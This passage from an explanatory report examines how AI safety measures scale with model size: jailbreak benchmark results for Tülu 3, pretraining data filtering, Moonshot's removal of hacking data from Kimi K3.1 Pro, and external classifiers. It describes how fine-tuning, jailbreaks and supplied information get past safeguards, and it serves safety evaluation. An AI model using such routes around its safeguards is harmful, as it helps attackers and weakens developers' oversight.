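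| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside published jailbreak prompts | 88.3 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 67.7 |

The later stages barely reduced refusals of plain harmful requests but weakened resistance to jailbreaks. The Do-Anything-Now score fell by 26 points at both sizes, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the 8B average and about 70% of the drop at 70B. The recipe's protection and its main weakness were therefore both present at 70B as well as at 8B. On WildJailbreakTest, the 70B model lost only 2.4 points, while the 8B model lost 7.9.

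The Do-Anything-Now benchmark also distorts the comparison between Meta's chat models. The 70B model scored lower than the 8B model on the other five benchmarks, but its average is slightly higher because it scored 80 on Do-Anything-Now and the 8B model scored 45.

The average also gives little weight to unnecessary refusals. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on four benchmarks, 44 on XSTest, and between 50 and 90 on WildJailbreakTest, depending on how the harmless prompts are counted. Its average would be between 82 and 89, about the same as the final Tülu 3 models. The safety average alone therefore can't distinguish the Tülu 3 models from one that refuses everything, though their results on other benchmarks show that they don't.

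All six benchmarks use fixed prompts and do not cover adaptive attacks, prompt injection or tampering. Ai2 kept a second set of benchmarks unseen during development for most other skills, but not for safety, so it may have tuned its data to these particular tests without noticing. In its model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*, Ai2 describes the models' safety training as limited and warns that they can produce problematic answers.

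The recipe also differed between sizes. Besides the shortened, mathematics-only reinforcement learning at 405B, Ai2 used a different set of DPO pairs for each size, built partly from the Tülu models' own answers. Using those answers probably helped the recipe transfer. In the Meta-SecAlign experiments, training a 70B model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on old answers from a weaker model. But the data therefore changed along with the model size. Ai2 also had little room to tune the settings at 405B, which could explain the lower score after supervised fine-tuning.

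### Filtering the training data of a 7B model

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves a model with less dangerous knowledge to withhold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading developers already do some filtering for safety. To measure its effect, a developer has to train a second model without the filter, which is very expensive for a large model.

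O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made this comparison at 6.9B. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for words on a list. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which covers about 92% of the pretraining data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to be about the dangerous topic.

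In the stronger version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topic, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than the best post-training defences in the comparison. Further training can quickly undo a refusal, but a filtered model has to learn the material first.

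Training a 6.9B model on 300 million tokens still takes only about 9 GPU-hours at the speed Meta reached in pretraining, or 35 at a tenth of the chip's peak. An attacker with enough relevant text could train for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal states on harmful text, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

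### How filtering might scale

The computation needed to filter training data depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier used 0.83% of the computation used to train one model. Filtering Llama 3 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens in the same way would take about 28 times as much computation as in *Deep Ignorance*, but this would be 0.014% of the computation used to train Llama 3 405B.

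There is also some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the tokens that a classifier marked as medical. They estimated how much computation a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models did.

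At 1.8B, the model with filtered tokens predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For filtered documents, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. The models in this study used an amount of text proportional to their size, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 7,000 in computation is then a factor of about 84 in parameters:

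1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 21 million.

The 1.8B model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. On two medical exams it did no better than guessing, while its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall.

Extending this trend to 70B means extrapolating to a model 39 times larger than any in the study. Filtering mistakes could also matter more at larger sizes. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous documents. If 550 billion tokens contain 100,000 such documents, 1,000 get through. In 15.6 trillion tokens of similar text, about 28,000 would. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a model trained on the larger dataset could learn more from what the filter missed. Rathi and Radford found that wrong labels made filtering less effective,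 although a stricter filter could make up for much of this.

Data filtering might also make refusals harder to train, because a model that has never seen a dangerous topic might not recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford cite two studies of toxic language in which filtering had this effect. In their own experiments, however, refusal training worked better on models trained with token filtering than on models trained without it. Their models are small and the topic was medicine, so a developer would need to repeat the test before relying on filtering and refusal training together.

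### Data removal in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

In October 2026, Moonshot AI published a comparison of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with and without data removal. Moonshot made this model by training Kimi K3 further, so the company could remove data from the later training without repeating the original pretraining.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security-related text in mid-training, a late stage that emphasises selected high-quality data, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new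 Kimi model*.

Moonshot then ran both versions through an internal test that gives an agent three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports most of the results below. The score for GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, comes from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report that includes Moonshot's full benchmark table.

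| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Without the data removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3. Removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor.

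Even this modest effect is uncertain. All five scores match a whole number of successes out of 21 (7, 12, 17, 18 and 19), which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the scores with and without the data removal differ by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The released model also scored 74.7 on ExploitBench and 20.7 on ExploitGym, two other hacking benchmarks in the IT之家 table. Three closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on both, which fits Moonshot's aim. But the effect of the removal can't be judged from these benchmarks without scores for the unfiltered version.

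It would be wrong to conclude from *Deep Ignorance* and K3.1 Pro that data filtering works at 7B and largely fails at 2.8 trillion. The two projects differ in almost every respect:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.9B, dense | 2.8T total, 104B active, MoE |
| Material removed | Text related to biological threats | Security-related text and tasks |
| Stages filtered | All training, from the beginning | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
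| Test | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Hacking tasks for an agent |
| Measured after further fine-tuning | Yes | Not in this comparison |

The stage of training at which the data was left out is probably the most important difference. Kimi K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and leaving data out of later training does not remove what a model has learned. The subject also matters, because answering questions about a particular virus requires specific facts that a filter can find and remove, while finding flaws in software draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A 7B model might therefore also have kept most of its hacking ability after the same treatment. To measure the effect of size, a developer would have to remove the same material from the training data of a small and a large model at the same stage, then give both the same test.

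### Classifiers outside the model

Developers who run a model on their own servers can also use a separate classifier to check users' requests, the model's answers or both, and block any it flags as harmful. Anthropic, for example, trains its Constitutional Classifiers on text generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

Using a separate classifier removes much of the scaling problem described so far. The large model's weights do not change, so the developer avoids a fine-tuning run on hundreds of GPUs and the risk of damaging the model's abilities. The developer can train and improve the classifier at 8B, then put the same classifier in front of a larger model. Part of the test also carries over, because an attack succeeds only if it gets past the classifier and the model then complies. If 3% of a set of attacks get past the classifier, at most 3% can succeed, however large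 or badly trained the main model is.

The relative cost depends on the size of the main model. Reading or writing a token takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter, so a classifier that reads every token once adds

active parameters of the classifier / active parameters of the main model

to the computation. For an 8B classifier this gives:

| Main model | Active parameters | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
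| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1B | 157% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 32B | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 11% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104B | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 2% |

The same classifier adds little computation to a dense 405B model but would more than double the computation of gpt-oss-120b. For MoE models, whether a classifier adds too much computation depends on the number of active parameters and hardly at all on total size.

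Making the main model larger does not make the classifier block fewer harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so over 90% of the blocked requests are harmless. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, only about 0.1% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. Developers therefore need to measure unnecessary refusals on real traffic.

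A small classifier in front of a large model can miss a disguised request that the large model can interpret, which lets the request through. This gap in capability can widen as the main model improves, so a classifier that protected an 8B model well may need to be larger or better trained to protect a 405B one.

Some classifiers avoid the gap by reading the main model's internal states instead of its text. They add very little computation because the model has already calculated those states. However, each classifier works only with the model it was trained on. Llama 3's hidden dimension is four times larger at 405B than at 8B, so a classifier trained on the smaller model cannot take the larger one's states as input. The developer must train and test a new classifier at each size, and results from a smaller model may not carry over to a larger one.

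Neither kind is a complete solution. Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found jailbreaks against both that need few resources. Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on either, because users can run the model without the classifier. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published a summary, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. Removing training data may therefore matter more than refusals for Kimi K3's successor.

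### gpt-oss and the meaning of "above 100B"

Surveys by Li and colleagues and by Deniz and colleagues differ on whether gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b is safer. The two models seem suited to a test of scale because OpenAI released both with open weights, but neither survey had versions without OpenAI's safety training for comparison.

Even a clear result for gpt-oss-120b would be weak evidence about a dense model of the same size. If the geometric-mean rule that O'Neill and colleagues found for fine-tuning losses also applied to safety, which nobody has established, these would be the equivalent dense sizes:

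| Model | Total | Active | Equivalent dense size |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 24B |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 43B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 405B |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T | 104B | 540B |

By this measure, Scout and gpt-oss-120b are smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. The only evidence from models that are large in both senses is the Tülu 3 scores, one tampering experiment and Moonshot's comparison.

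### What outsiders cannot infer about closed models

The most capable closed models may be larger than any of these, but without published parameter counts, readers can't tell whether size contributed to improvements in their safety scores. Suppose three successive models from one company answer 12%, 8% and 5% of harmful requests. Size may have helped if each model is three times larger than the last, but if all three are the same size, the improvement must come from training, data or filters.

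A model's price is a poor guide to its size because prices depend on the number of active parameters, the hardware, the length of the model's reasoning and the company's profit margin.

Outsiders usually also cannot separate the model from the classifiers around it. If m is the share of attacks on which the model itself would comply, and c is the share of those that a classifier blocks, the user sees a success rate of

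m × (1 − c).

If a model complies with 20% of attacks and sits behind a classifier that blocks 90% of them, 2% of attacks succeed. A model that complies with only 4% has much better safety training, but its attack success rate is also 2% if its classifier blocks half. Someone testing both through a paid interface would find no difference. The rate could also change without any change to the model if the company later replaced the classifier.

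Official evaluators sometimes get access that resolves this. TechInformed reports that in the comparison with Kimi K3, they tested the closed US models with the system-level safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. This setting is suitable for measuring what a model can do, but it does not show how well the public product is protected, and ordinary researchers cannot reproduce it.

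Disclosing a model's size is also not enough to show how a safety method scales. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states the base model's parameter count, and the company published scores with and without its data removal, but only for one model size. Maier notes that the launch post for K3.1 Pro gives no details of the training data or computation. A developer that wants to keep exact parameter counts secret could still publish a useful result by applying one safety method to a small and a large model, reporting both models' scores with and without it, and saying roughly how many times larger the second model is.
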